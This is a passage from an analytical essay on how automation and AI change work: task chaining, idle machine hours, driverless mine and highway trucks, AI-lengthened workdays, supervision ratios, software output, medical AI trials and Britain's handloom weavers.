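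The number of tasks in a job also affects whether automation replaces the worker. A newsletter post by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares two firms that could each automate one task for $10 million. In one firm, the worker has 19 other tasks, so the firm must keep paying the worker. In the other, the automated task is the only one left, so the firm saves the whole wage. The post therefore rates long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, as more at risk than management consultants, although exposure indices rank the consultants higher.

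These arguments for human workers assume that machines cannot take the next step. That assumption may fail even where people do the step better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps in a "chain", and a person checks only the final output. Handing a step in the middle of the chain back to a person adds another stop.

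Suppose an analyst takes 15 minutes to run an analysis, and AI then drafts the report. The draft is right 90 percent of the time, and each check takes the analyst 30 minutes. If the AI tries again after every failure, checking takes 33 minutes on average, and the whole job takes 48. Suppose the AI can also run the analysis and gets it right 80 percent of the time. Checking the analysis separately would take about 38 minutes on average, longer than the 15 minutes the analyst needs to run it. But if the AI does both steps, the analyst can check them together. The AI gets both steps right 72 percent of the time, so checking takes 42 minutes on average. This is less than 48 minutes, so the firm gives the analysis to the AI.

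The analyst keeps the analysis step while the AI's success rate on it is below 69 percent and loses the step entirely above that. Improving the AI from 50 to 65 percent does not affect the analyst's role, so a long period in which AI improves and jobs stay the same is weak evidence that the remaining human steps are safe.

Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's models. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighboring ones. This does not prove that chaining is the cause, because neighboring steps may be alike. The researchers partly address this by comparing similar steps across different workflows. A language model worked out the order of steps for part of the data, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners had put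 in order.

Historically, machines have rarely taken over every task in an occupation. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Most machines in those decades did only one kind of task, so this history is weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole sequence of tasks. Once a machine does every task in an occupation, a lower price can still raise sales, but the extra sales no longer create jobs in that occupation.

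## Machines that run longer and reach farther: mines, trucks and remote sites

Many machines stand idle for much of the week because nobody is there to run them. In the survey data that Shapiro (1996) analyzed in *Macroeconomic Implications of Variation in the Workweek of Capital*, the workweek of capital in US manufacturing averaged 97 hours out of a possible 168 between 1974 and 1992, so the average plant stood idle for about ten hours a day.

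Economists often count the machines firms own and ignore how long the machines run. Shapiro corrects for this by multiplying the stock of capital, K, by its workweek, S. Ten trucks running 100 hours a week supply the same 1,000 truck-hours as twenty running 50. A firm can raise S by adding shifts, lengthening them or opening on more days. A statistician who counts only the trucks would mistake the output from the extra hours for better technology.

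### The cost of a night shift

Firms leave machines idle at night mainly because night work costs more. Shapiro puts the premium at 25 percent or more, and whether a night shift is worth it depends on how much the machine costs.

Suppose a machine costs its owner $100 a day whether or not it runs, and its operator earns $30 an hour by day and $37.50 at night. A firm that needs 16 machine-hours a day can buy two machines and run both by day, for $200 in machine costs and $480 in wages. It can also buy one machine and run it for two shifts, for $100 in machine costs and $540 in wages, which saves $40 a day. If each machine cost only $40 a day, the firm would do better to buy two and leave both idle at night. The break-even point is $60 a day, the night premium for an eight-hour shift. In general, a night shift pays if

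daily cost of the machine > premium × day wage × hours in the shift × crew size

With a crew of three, the machine would have to cost more than $180 a day.

Foss, in *Changing utilization of fixed capital*, describes the same trade-off and finds that US manufacturing plants ran about 25 percent more hours a week in 1976 than in 1929. Foss attributes the rise mostly to multiple shifts, which spread as production came to need more equipment per worker. Rising night premiums held plant hours back until the late 1950s, after which the premiums failed to keep pace with ordinary pay. Owners of small firms tended to avoid late shifts, apparently because they valued their own leisure. Between 1948 and 1976, longer hours accounted for only about 0.1 percentage points of the 3.5 percent annual growth in manufacturing output, partly because refineries, steelworks and some other plants had always run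 around the clock.

Meanwhile, the share of US employees who work late at night has fallen. In *The Twenty-four Hour Economy or Rolled-up Sidewalks*, Biddle and Hamermesh (2026) estimate that about 15 percent were at work at 11 p.m. in the 1970s and that the share fell by about four percentage points, more than a quarter, by 2023. They hold the length of the working day constant and use surveys of usual schedules up to 2004 and time diaries after that. The two sources differ by as much as five or six points at some hours, so they add up the changes within each source instead of comparing levels across them.

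Rising incomes may explain much of the decline in night work, because people who earn more can afford to turn it down. The evidence is indirect. Changes in workers' age, education and industry account for only a third to a half of the fall in work between midnight and 3 a.m. up to 2004. Top earners also moved out of night work faster than the lowest earners, which fits the income explanation, although this pattern is weaker after 2003. The pay premium for working before dawn rose by about three percentage points after 2000. Retail was the exception among large industries because stores stayed open longer, and by 2007 more than 2,200 Walmart supercenters were open 24 hours a day. France shows a similar move away from night work, but Britain does not.

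Shapiro's survey data show that plant hours kept rising between 1974 and 1992, while fewer people worked at night. Both can be true if each plant needs fewer people on its night shift.

A firm pays no night premium for a machine without an operator. Suppose a driving system costs $15 an hour at any time of day. Driving for 16 machine-hours then costs $240 whether the firm runs two machines by day or one machine for two shifts, so using one machine saves the whole cost of the second. Expensive sensors strengthen the incentive to run long hours. Foss reports a similar effect with large computers. Firms ran them for very long hours because they were so expensive, until cheap small computers weakened the incentive.

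The firm in this example still uses 16 machine-hours a day, so running a machine longer can save equipment without adding output. The workweek of capital can therefore rise without envelope expansion.

### Driverless trucks at a coal mine

The Chinese mine mentioned earlier, which recovered two hours a day with driverless trucks, is the Yimin open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence*, tested a system there called YuGong. Each truck carries laser scanners, cameras and radar, and roadside sensors cover its blind spots. Dispatching software tells the trucks where to load and unload. A virtual copy of the mine tracks the real trucks and predicts what they will do next. The system stops a truck if its virtual copy is about to roll over.

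The trial used five trucks with a capacity of 220 tons each, one electric shovel and one bulldozer. Chen and colleagues compared the trucks with human drivers:

| Measure | Human drivers | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Loading time | 300 seconds | 265 seconds |
| Unloading time | 180 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Top speed, empty | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Top speed, full | 30 km/h | 33 km/h |
| Daily time lost to shift changes | 2 hours | None |
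| Maximum trips per truck per day | 26 | 35 |

The two extra hours of operation a day explain only about a quarter of the 35 percent gain in trips. Twenty-six trips in 22 hours take about 51 minutes each, and at that pace a truck running all 24 hours would make about 28. Faster loading and unloading add half a trip. If the trucks moved at top speed the rest of the time, the higher speeds would bring the total to about 34, and less waiting at the shovel could account for the last trip.

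Most of the gain therefore seems to come from speed. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher speed limits to better planning and control, which is plausible, but a speed limit is also a management decision. The trial does not show how many trips human drivers would have made with the same limits and dispatching software.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The figures of 26 and 35 are maximums, and the main text does not give the trial's length or explain how the researchers measured the human crews. The paper lists Waytous, a Beijing company that sells driverless mining systems, as an affiliation, so at least some of the people involved had a commercial interest in the result. The introduction describes the system's efficiency as "comparable" to human operators', but the results section claims an advantage.

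The trial is stronger evidence that the trucks can work in harsh conditions. They ran for 24 hours without human intervention and worked through snow, fog, dust and temperatures down to −42°C, although they slowed down in bad weather. Chen and colleagues also report fuel savings of more than 12 percent per ton. More than 30 mines have since adopted the system, and its trucks have driven 4.1 million kilometers without what Chen and colleagues call a major accident. Engineers must adjust the software with local data for each new mine, so the trucks' operating limits at one mine do not automatically apply at the next.

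The paper does not report how many drivers the trucks replaced. If each driver works 1,800 hours a year, as assumed earlier, running one truck 22 hours a day takes between four and five drivers, so the five trucks would have needed about 22 drivers.

### What happens to the drivers

More than 3,800 driverless haul trucks were working in surface mines worldwide by 2025, according to GlobalData figures reported in Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. China had the most and Australia came second. If each truck would otherwise have run around the clock with human drivers, the fleet does the work of about 17,000 people, including drivers that new mines never had to hire.

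In the Pilbara, an iron-mining region in Western Australia, more than 90 percent of Rio Tinto's truck fleet is autonomous. Automation extends the reach of controllers near Perth Airport, who watch the trucks from more than 1,500 kilometers away. BHP's South Flank mine runs 41 driverless trucks, and Hancock Iron Ore's Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025.

Mining companies emphasize retraining. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise machines from a control room, while others chose to leave. BHP has put about A$300 million into two training centers. Because the program also recruits people who have never worked in mining, the spending is weak evidence of how many drivers found new jobs at BHP.

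Control rooms do not have jobs for every driver. South Flank's 41 trucks would need about 180 human drivers to run the same hours as before. If one controller could watch ten trucks, the mine would need about 20 controllers to cover day and night. The other drivers would have to move into maintenance, drilling or other work, or leave. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, told Evans that people's roles are mainly changing and that whole jobs are not disappearing. That can be true of the people who stay even as the number of drivers falls.

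Evans reports that Australia's Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, a government-funded body, projects that the number of truck drivers, along with welders and flame cutters, will drop by more than 10 percent by 2028. Driverless trucks do not replace welders, so the projection does not isolate their effect on jobs. Australian mines also report shortages of skilled workers. Where a mine could not have filled its driving jobs, driverless trucks expand its operations by doing some work that would otherwise go undone.

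### Long-haul trucks and the driving-hours rules

Open-pit mines can choose their own shift patterns, but on US highways federal hours-of-service rules limit how long truck drivers can work. A driver may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take 10 hours off. The driver must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving, and generally may not drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days.

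In February 2026, Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, announced a driverless route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. At an average of 65 miles an hour, the trip takes a little over 15 hours. A driver working alone has to stop after 11 hours and needs about 26 hours for the trip, including rest and a break. The driverless truck cuts the trip time by about 40 percent, somewhat less than the half Aurora has claimed, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026). However, meals and waits for parking can lengthen a human driver's trip.

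The effect on a truck's workweek is larger. The 70-hour rule allows a driver an average of about 61 hours a week, enough for four one-way trips. A driverless truck that ran 20 hours a day could make nine. A haulage company with 36 loads a week on this route would need nine trucks with solo drivers, or four driverless trucks. Switching to driverless trucks would save five trucks and replace nine drivers while moving the same amount of freight.

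The legal limit on driving time applies to each driver, so two drivers who take turns can already run a long route without stopping for the night. A company can also hand a trailer from one driver to another along the way. A driverless truck therefore adds freight only when a load is too urgent for one driver and would not earn enough to pay for two, or when the company cannot find drivers. Aurora says its 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso is hard to staff and hard for a driver to finish in one day (Trucking Dive, 2025). At 65 miles an hour the trip takes just over nine hours, which is legal but leaves little room for delays.

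Aurora's trucks have reached these hours and distances in steps. In the spring of 2025 they began driving between Dallas and Houston, only by day and in clear weather. Night driving followed in July 2025, and Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes it as a large increase in how much each truck could work. Bad weather, including rain, fog and wind, still constrained the company's driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time that year, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). If that meant the trucks were parked, each could run for at most 101 hours a week, still well above one driver's 61. New software in early 2026 allowed the trucks to drive in those conditions, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Aurora Adds 1,000-Mile Driverless Run from Fort Worth to Phoenix* (2026) reports ten routes after the update.

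For much of this time, someone still rode in the cab. Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked for observers a couple of weeks after the first driverless trips, and they were still on board when the Phoenix route opened. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance told Overdrive that driving-time limits apply to a safety driver who may have to take over, but not to an observer who has no part in the driving. A truck with an observer can therefore run for more than 11 hours, but the company still has to pay the observer.

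In July 2026, Aurora put a new fleet of International trucks on the road. It had planned to run them without observers, and Aurora (2026) announced that they operate "without a person behind the wheel". According to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026), the company had 25 trucks operating on July 29, only a handful of them from the new fleet, and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Paccar did not yet plan to remove drivers from its own autonomous trucks. Aurora's rival Kodiak had still not begun driverless long-haul service in September, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that Kodiak's safety case was 93 percent complete.

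Aurora's accounts show that its haulage is still far from cheap. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in $1 million and spent $6 million to provide the service, before research and other costs. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2 million and lost $270 million, most of it on research and development. Aurora aims to cover the direct cost of its service by the end of 2026, partly by halving the cost of its hardware. Until it does, the price a haulage company pays is weak evidence of whether a driverless truck is cheaper than a driver.

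Aurora's safety record is good but short. The company reports more than 250,000 driverless miles up to January 2026 without a collision that it attributes to its system. By a common statistical rule, zero such collisions in that distance is consistent with a true rate as high as about one per 83,000 miles. US trucks have roughly one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Aurora would need hundreds of times more miles for a comparison of deaths. Aurora also decides for itself which collisions its system caused, so an outside assessment would need details of the crashes it excluded.

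Legal limits are loosening too. In August 2026, California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the state's new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### A sand route in Texas

Aurora's plan for hauling sand looks more like the mine than like the Phoenix route. Oil and gas producers pump sand into wells to hold open cracks in the rock, and many now work around the clock. Detmar Logistics carries sand to them along a 60-mile route in West Texas. Aurora planned to run its trucks on this route for more than 20 hours a day, which it said would effectively double Detmar's capacity. In February 2026 the trucks still carried human supervisors.

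The 11-hour limit hardly matters on a 60-mile route, because a second driver can take over the truck at either end. Detmar could have doubled each truck's hours by hiring a night shift. Whether the driverless trucks add capacity depends on what that shift would have cost and whether enough people in West Texas would take the work. If Detmar would have hired night drivers, the driverless trucks are replacing them on the night hauls.

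### Driving on Mars

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time, and automation has no driver to replace. Planners usually send a day's instructions at once. To plot a safe path themselves, they need images of the ground ahead, and its cameras can show only a limited stretch from where the rover is parked.

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, can take images as it drives, map the rocks and slopes, and choose its own way around them. In its first Martian year, its navigation software evaluated 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometers it drove, according to a 2023 paper in *Science Robotics*. The longest stretch without human review was about 700 meters. Opportunity, an earlier rover, drove about 45 kilometers in 14 years, but its software evaluated only about 5 percent of that distance, or 2.4 kilometers.

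The rover drove itself for 88 percent of the distance, about 15.6 kilometers, but planners could have plotted some of that by hand, more slowly. To measure how much automation extended the rover's range, engineers would need to estimate how far it would have gone on hand-plotted drives alone. Even so, this is close to a pure case of automation that extends operating limits. The planners still choose where the rover should go, and a longer drive gives the scientists more rocks to study.

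### Which work would not have happened

Extra operating hours are a poor guide to how much automation expands hauling at the Yimin mine. Each truck makes 35 trips a day, and 26 of them replace trips that drivers made. The other nine are expansion if the mine can use them. At the trucks' faster pace, only about three of the nine fit within the two hours that shift changes used to take up. The other six come from quicker trips during hours when people were already driving. If the mine needs no more hauling, it can run about a quarter fewer trucks, and all of the trips become substitution.

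Even beyond eleven hours of driving, automating highway trucks mostly replaces workers, since a second driver could have covered the extra hours. The table gives the result of the counterfactual test for each case.

| Case | Expansion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Yimin trucks | Up to 9 of 35 daily trips per truck, at any hour | The 26 trips that drivers made |
| Fort Worth to Phoenix | Loads that one driver would deliver too late and two would make too expensive | Other loads, including the hours past the legal limit |
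| Texas sand route | Hauls, mostly at night, that Detmar could not have staffed | Hauls by current drivers or a night shift it would have hired |
| Perseverance | Distance beyond what planners could have plotted in the same time | Some of the planners' route-plotting |

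## Workers who produce more with AI: longer days, more machines each, extra work

When a mine switches to driverless trucks, the trucks run for more hours with less human work. Office workers who use AI tools stay in their jobs and get more done, but the tools often seem to have lengthened their working day.

### Longer days

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, measured working time with the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent the previous day in 15-minute steps. They used diaries from 2004 to 2023 and left out the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than those who build it. The remaining 124,385 respondents worked an average of 35.2 hours a week, which the researchers estimated by multiplying each respondent's single day of work by seven.

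Jiang and colleagues studied the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 using an existing index of how much ChatGPT could help with each occupation's tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in occupations at the upper quartile of this index than in those at the lower quartile, and weekly leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. For the full two decades, they built their own index, using a GPT model to compare about 9,000 heavily cited AI patents with the task descriptions of each occupation. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of this second index is associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. The difference falls to 1.15 hours when they compare each occupation only with itself over time, which removes the long hours that managers and analysts, two highly exposed groups, worked regardless of AI.

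The researchers explain the longer day with a standard model of an employer and an employee. The employer can't observe effort directly, only output, which also depends on luck. It therefore pays a fixed sum plus a share of output. A larger share encourages effort but leaves more of the employee's pay to chance. In the textbook version, the best share and the resulting effort are:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × v ÷ p²)

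effort = share × p ÷ c

Here p is the output from a unit of effort, c measures how burdensome effort is to the employee, r is the employee's dislike of risk, and v is the variation in output due to luck. With all four set to 1, the share is a half and effort is 0.5. If AI raises p by 20 percent, effort rises to 0.71, because each unit of effort produces more and the employer also offers a larger share. If AI monitoring halves v, effort rises to 0.67, although the employee produces no more per unit of effort.

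Bargaining power does not appear in these formulas because it changes only the fixed sum. It does affect hours if people in the model want more time off as they become better off. Employees who can claim much of the gain from AI then take part of it as leisure, while those with weak bargaining power do not.

Jiang and colleagues test each explanation separately. For complementarity, they compare occupations by how much AI patents help with the work rather than replace it. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile is associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week and higher hourly pay. The GPT model classified 77 percent of the pairings as helpful, mostly from patent titles and abstracts, so this test depends on how accurate those classifications are.

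To test whether monitoring lengthened the workweek, the researchers compared hours before and after the pandemic began in 2020 in 65 occupations that people could do from home. Employees in occupations at the upper quartile of exposure to AI surveillance added 2.2 hours a week relative to those at the lower quartile. The self-employed, who have no employer watching them, showed no such pattern. That contrast makes monitoring the best supported of the three explanations, though the self-employed were only about a tenth of respondents.

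The evidence on bargaining is that AI's effect on working time was 2.9 hours a week smaller where employers were under the most pressure to keep skilled staff, a difference about as large as the average effect. Workers in more exposed occupations also rated their employers lower on the review site Glassdoor, but only by 0.026 points on a five-point scale. The researchers found no link between exposure and employment, so the longer days probably do not come from covering for dismissed colleagues.

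ChatGPT is unlikely to explain all of the 3.75 hours. The researchers cite a McKinsey survey in which only a third of organizations used generative AI in 2023. If a third of the workers in the more exposed occupations used it, and nobody in the less exposed ones did, each user would have had to work about 11 more hours a week to produce the gap. Workers in an exposed occupation may not use AI, and other changes in 2023 may have affected the same occupations. The diaries also end before most of today's tools existed.

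Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley observed and interviewed employees at a 200-person US technology company for eight months in 2025. Laura Counts, writing for the university, reports that the employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread work over more of the day, often without being asked. The study had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how days get longer than of how much longer they get.

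In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. As AI use spread, the average developer's active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Output grew much more, about doubling, and the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase that the researchers attribute to AI.

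An office worker who adds 3.75 hours to the average week at the same output per hour produces about 11 percent more, so part of a rise in weekly output may come from working in the evenings.

### More machines for each worker

In 1802, a US weaver worked one handloom, and by 1902 a weaver ran seven or eight power looms, according to Bessen. A power loom moves the shuttle by itself, which leaves the weaver to fix broken threads and restart stopped looms. The number of looms one person can run depends on how much attention each one needs. A weaver with eight looms can give each an average of at most 7.5 minutes an hour, so any device that reduces stoppages lets the mill assign more looms to each weaver.

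*Advice, not control* (2026), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, reports a comparable ratio for cars, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests for information from the driving software, which can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. If every car were on the road, each could take up an average of at most 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour.

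The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour a remote assistance agent is on duty. If a taxi driver completes two rides an hour, those 34 rides would take about 17 hours of driving.

That figure leaves out most of the people who keep the service running, including technicians, cleaners, customer support staff and field crews who go out to stuck vehicles. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 model, based partly on interviews with 27 operational and regulatory experts, in which robotaxis need 57 to 76 percent fewer frontline workers than ordinary taxis. Each remaining worker would do the work of 2.3 to 4.2 people in an ordinary taxi service, far fewer than 17 or 43. These numbers come from a modeled scenario, and actual staffing will depend on how reliable the cars are.

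It is also unclear whether the ratio will rise or fall, because the companies do not publish the most useful number, which is how often remote staff step in. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Markey, Waymo and six other US developers of driverless vehicles all refused to disclose it. Waymo's cars cover about 340 miles for each agent-hour. If a request takes one minute and agents spend half their time on requests, there is one request every 11 miles. If agents spend only a tenth of their time on requests, there is one every 57 miles, and each agent could handle several times as many cars as now.

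Robotaxi companies have used most of this gain to cut staff hours per ride. Lower fares could also lead to more rides, but Salvador reports that robotaxis still cost passengers more than ordinary ride-hailing in both the United States and China. Until that changes, cheaper supervision cannot attract many new passengers through lower fares. A city could still gain rides at hours or in places that drivers avoid.

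Programmers now also supervise several machines at once, but nobody seems to have published a reliable number of AI agents per programmer. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Willison (2026) quotes Ranganathan and Ye, who describe people writing code by hand while AI produced another version, or running several agents in parallel. At Anthropic, the typical number of consecutive actions that its coding tool, Claude Code, completed before it needed human input doubled from about 10 to about 20 in six months of 2025. But more than half of the engineers and researchers in a company survey said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Like weavers tending several looms, they had to keep checking on the machines, while remote operators can wait for a request.

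### Work that nobody would have done

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also asked staff what percentage of their work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that no one would have done it. This question closely matches the distinction between envelope expansion and substitution. The average answer from 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 was 27 percent (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude in about 59 percent of their work, so by their own estimate about 16 percent of all their work was expansion.

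The extra work included interactive data dashboards, documentation, testing, and experiments too speculative to be worth doing by hand. Staff also fixed small annoyances they had put up with for years. These fixes made up 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks, so usage records give the survey some support. Ranganathan and Ye also found that people at the company they studied revived tasks they had long put off.

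The 27 percent is a rough number. The form offered bands 20 percentage points wide, starting with 0 to 20 percent. If Anthropic counted each band at its midpoint, the average could not have been below 10 percent. Anthropic also sells the model, and its staff had early access to it and were unusually skilled at using it. People are also poor judges of such effects. Anthropic points to research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

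When the company's engineers adopted Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted into a program) per engineer per day rose by 67 percent. If the tool caused the entire increase, 67 of every 167 merged pull requests, or 40 percent, would not have existed without it. That is more than twice the share that staff reported.

One reason may be timing, since a fix that someone would have made next year counts as expansion this year, though an employee could reasonably say it would have happened anyway. Pull requests also vary in size, and many of the extra ones may be small. The 16 percent is probably the better guide to what the company gained over several years, and the 40 percent to how much faster it changed its code in a given month.

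### From code to software that people use

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told developers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months and gave them AI coding tools without a spending limit. Output barely changed at the announcement, but by April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

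To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using the tools and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use increased. The heaviest users tripled their output, and light users gained nothing. The rest of the growth occurred among all developers at the same time, and the data cannot show whether AI caused it. Under two stricter statistical methods, the average gain from adoption was only about 14 to 18 percent. All of these figures come from a company with generous budgets and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was small and statistically uncertain.

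The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the growth came mainly from new features and bug fixes, so splitting changes to meet the public target does not explain the result. The company also did not use the gain to shrink its workforce. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while output per developer rose about 2.1-fold, which implies that roughly one and a half times as many people were contributing code.

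The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each one handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers eventually covered 84 percent of pull requests, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68. People still reviewed more pull requests in total because the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, of which people reviewed about 89, there were 310 by April 2026, of which people reviewed about 211. They reviewed them with less care, since the share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39 percent to 21.

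Writing more code does not necessarily produce more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI tools on later stages of software production as well, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

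| What the researchers counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180 percent, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps in between, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

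The gain shrinks again when the software reaches users. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and modestly on Google Play. Demirer and colleagues found no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months in any of the four marketplaces they examined, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

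How much AI has expanded software production therefore depends on what one counts. For every 100 commits the developers would have made anyway, they added 180, and for every 100 releases, they added 30. The app stores show no added use. Releases are a better measure than commits because people can use a release, but the data leave out software that companies write for internal use. Much of the output at the company that He and colleagues studied would not appear in an app store either, and the researchers did not measure what the added code accomplished.

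### Two medical trials

Medicine has better evidence on cause and effect, because clinics can randomly assign patients or whole working days to AI. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from images of the retina without a doctor. Patients the software clears don't need to be examined by a specialist.

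The trial randomly assigned 105 clinic days in Bangladesh to run with or without the software. The clinic used the software on 51 days, for 494 patients with diabetes, and specialists worked without it on 54 days, with 499 patients. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour with the software and 1.14 without it, a gain of 40 percent. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which sells this kind of software, but the trial fixed its main measure in advance, which leaves less room for choosing favorable results.

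The trial enrolled 9.7 patients with diabetes per day with the software and 9.2 without it, which suggests that most of the gain was saved specialist time, although enrollment is an imperfect measure of how many people a clinic could see. The saved hours expand care if the clinic uses them to see patients its specialists would not otherwise have reached, as a clinic short of eye doctors probably would.

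The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI on breast X-rays, which two radiologists ordinarily read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how, in the AI group, software first rated each image's risk, then sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. It also marked suspicious areas. About 90 percent of the images went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists therefore did about 1,100 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, a 45 percent cut, close to the reported 44 percent fall in reading workload.

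The first analysis checked safety. Among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. In a later analysis, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

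Finding more cancers helps only if those cancers would have caused harm. Most of the extra ones were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which that paper's expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. The AI group also had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings, as one would expect if the software caught some of them early. That difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show only that AI was no worse.

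In MASAI, the software did not bring in more women, so it saved labor by reducing the number of readings. Under the earlier definitions, the roughly 900 readings saved per 1,000 women are substitution, which left the hospitals with spare radiologist time. The 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women are closer to expansion, since two radiologists working without the software would probably have missed them at that screening.

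With 44 percent less work per woman, the same radiologists could read images for about 1.8 times as many women. Some health systems could use that capacity. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists at a time when guidelines have begun recommending screening for women aged 70 to 74 and for those in their forties. If a program uses the saved readings to invite women it previously lacked the staff to screen, most of the saving goes toward expanding screening. A program that keeps its age limits and leaves vacant radiology posts unfilled does the same number of screenings with fewer staff.

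## Machines and software that take over workers' jobs

When software takes over radiologists' readings, the radiologists usually have other work to do, because hospitals are short of them. Britain's handloom weavers, who made cloth at home, had little other work to turn to when factories installed power looms in the early nineteenth century. They are the clearest historical case of machines replacing workers, although for decades their pay fell while they kept their jobs.

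### The handloom weavers

The automation of spinning helped weavers at first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven, and weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

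Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two of them could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Between 1806 and 1820, weavers' pay fell while their numbers rose (a shilling was 12 pence):

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Weekly pay in cotton factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 121 pence |
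| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 124 pence |

Pay per weaver fell by 59 percent while the number of weavers grew by 30 percent, so the trade's total earnings fell by 46 percent. By 1830 weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence, even though weavers by most accounts worked much longer days. Parliament's investigators calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820.

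The number of handloom weavers did not fall until the 1830s, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Anyone judging the power loom by that number would have seen no harm for about twenty years.

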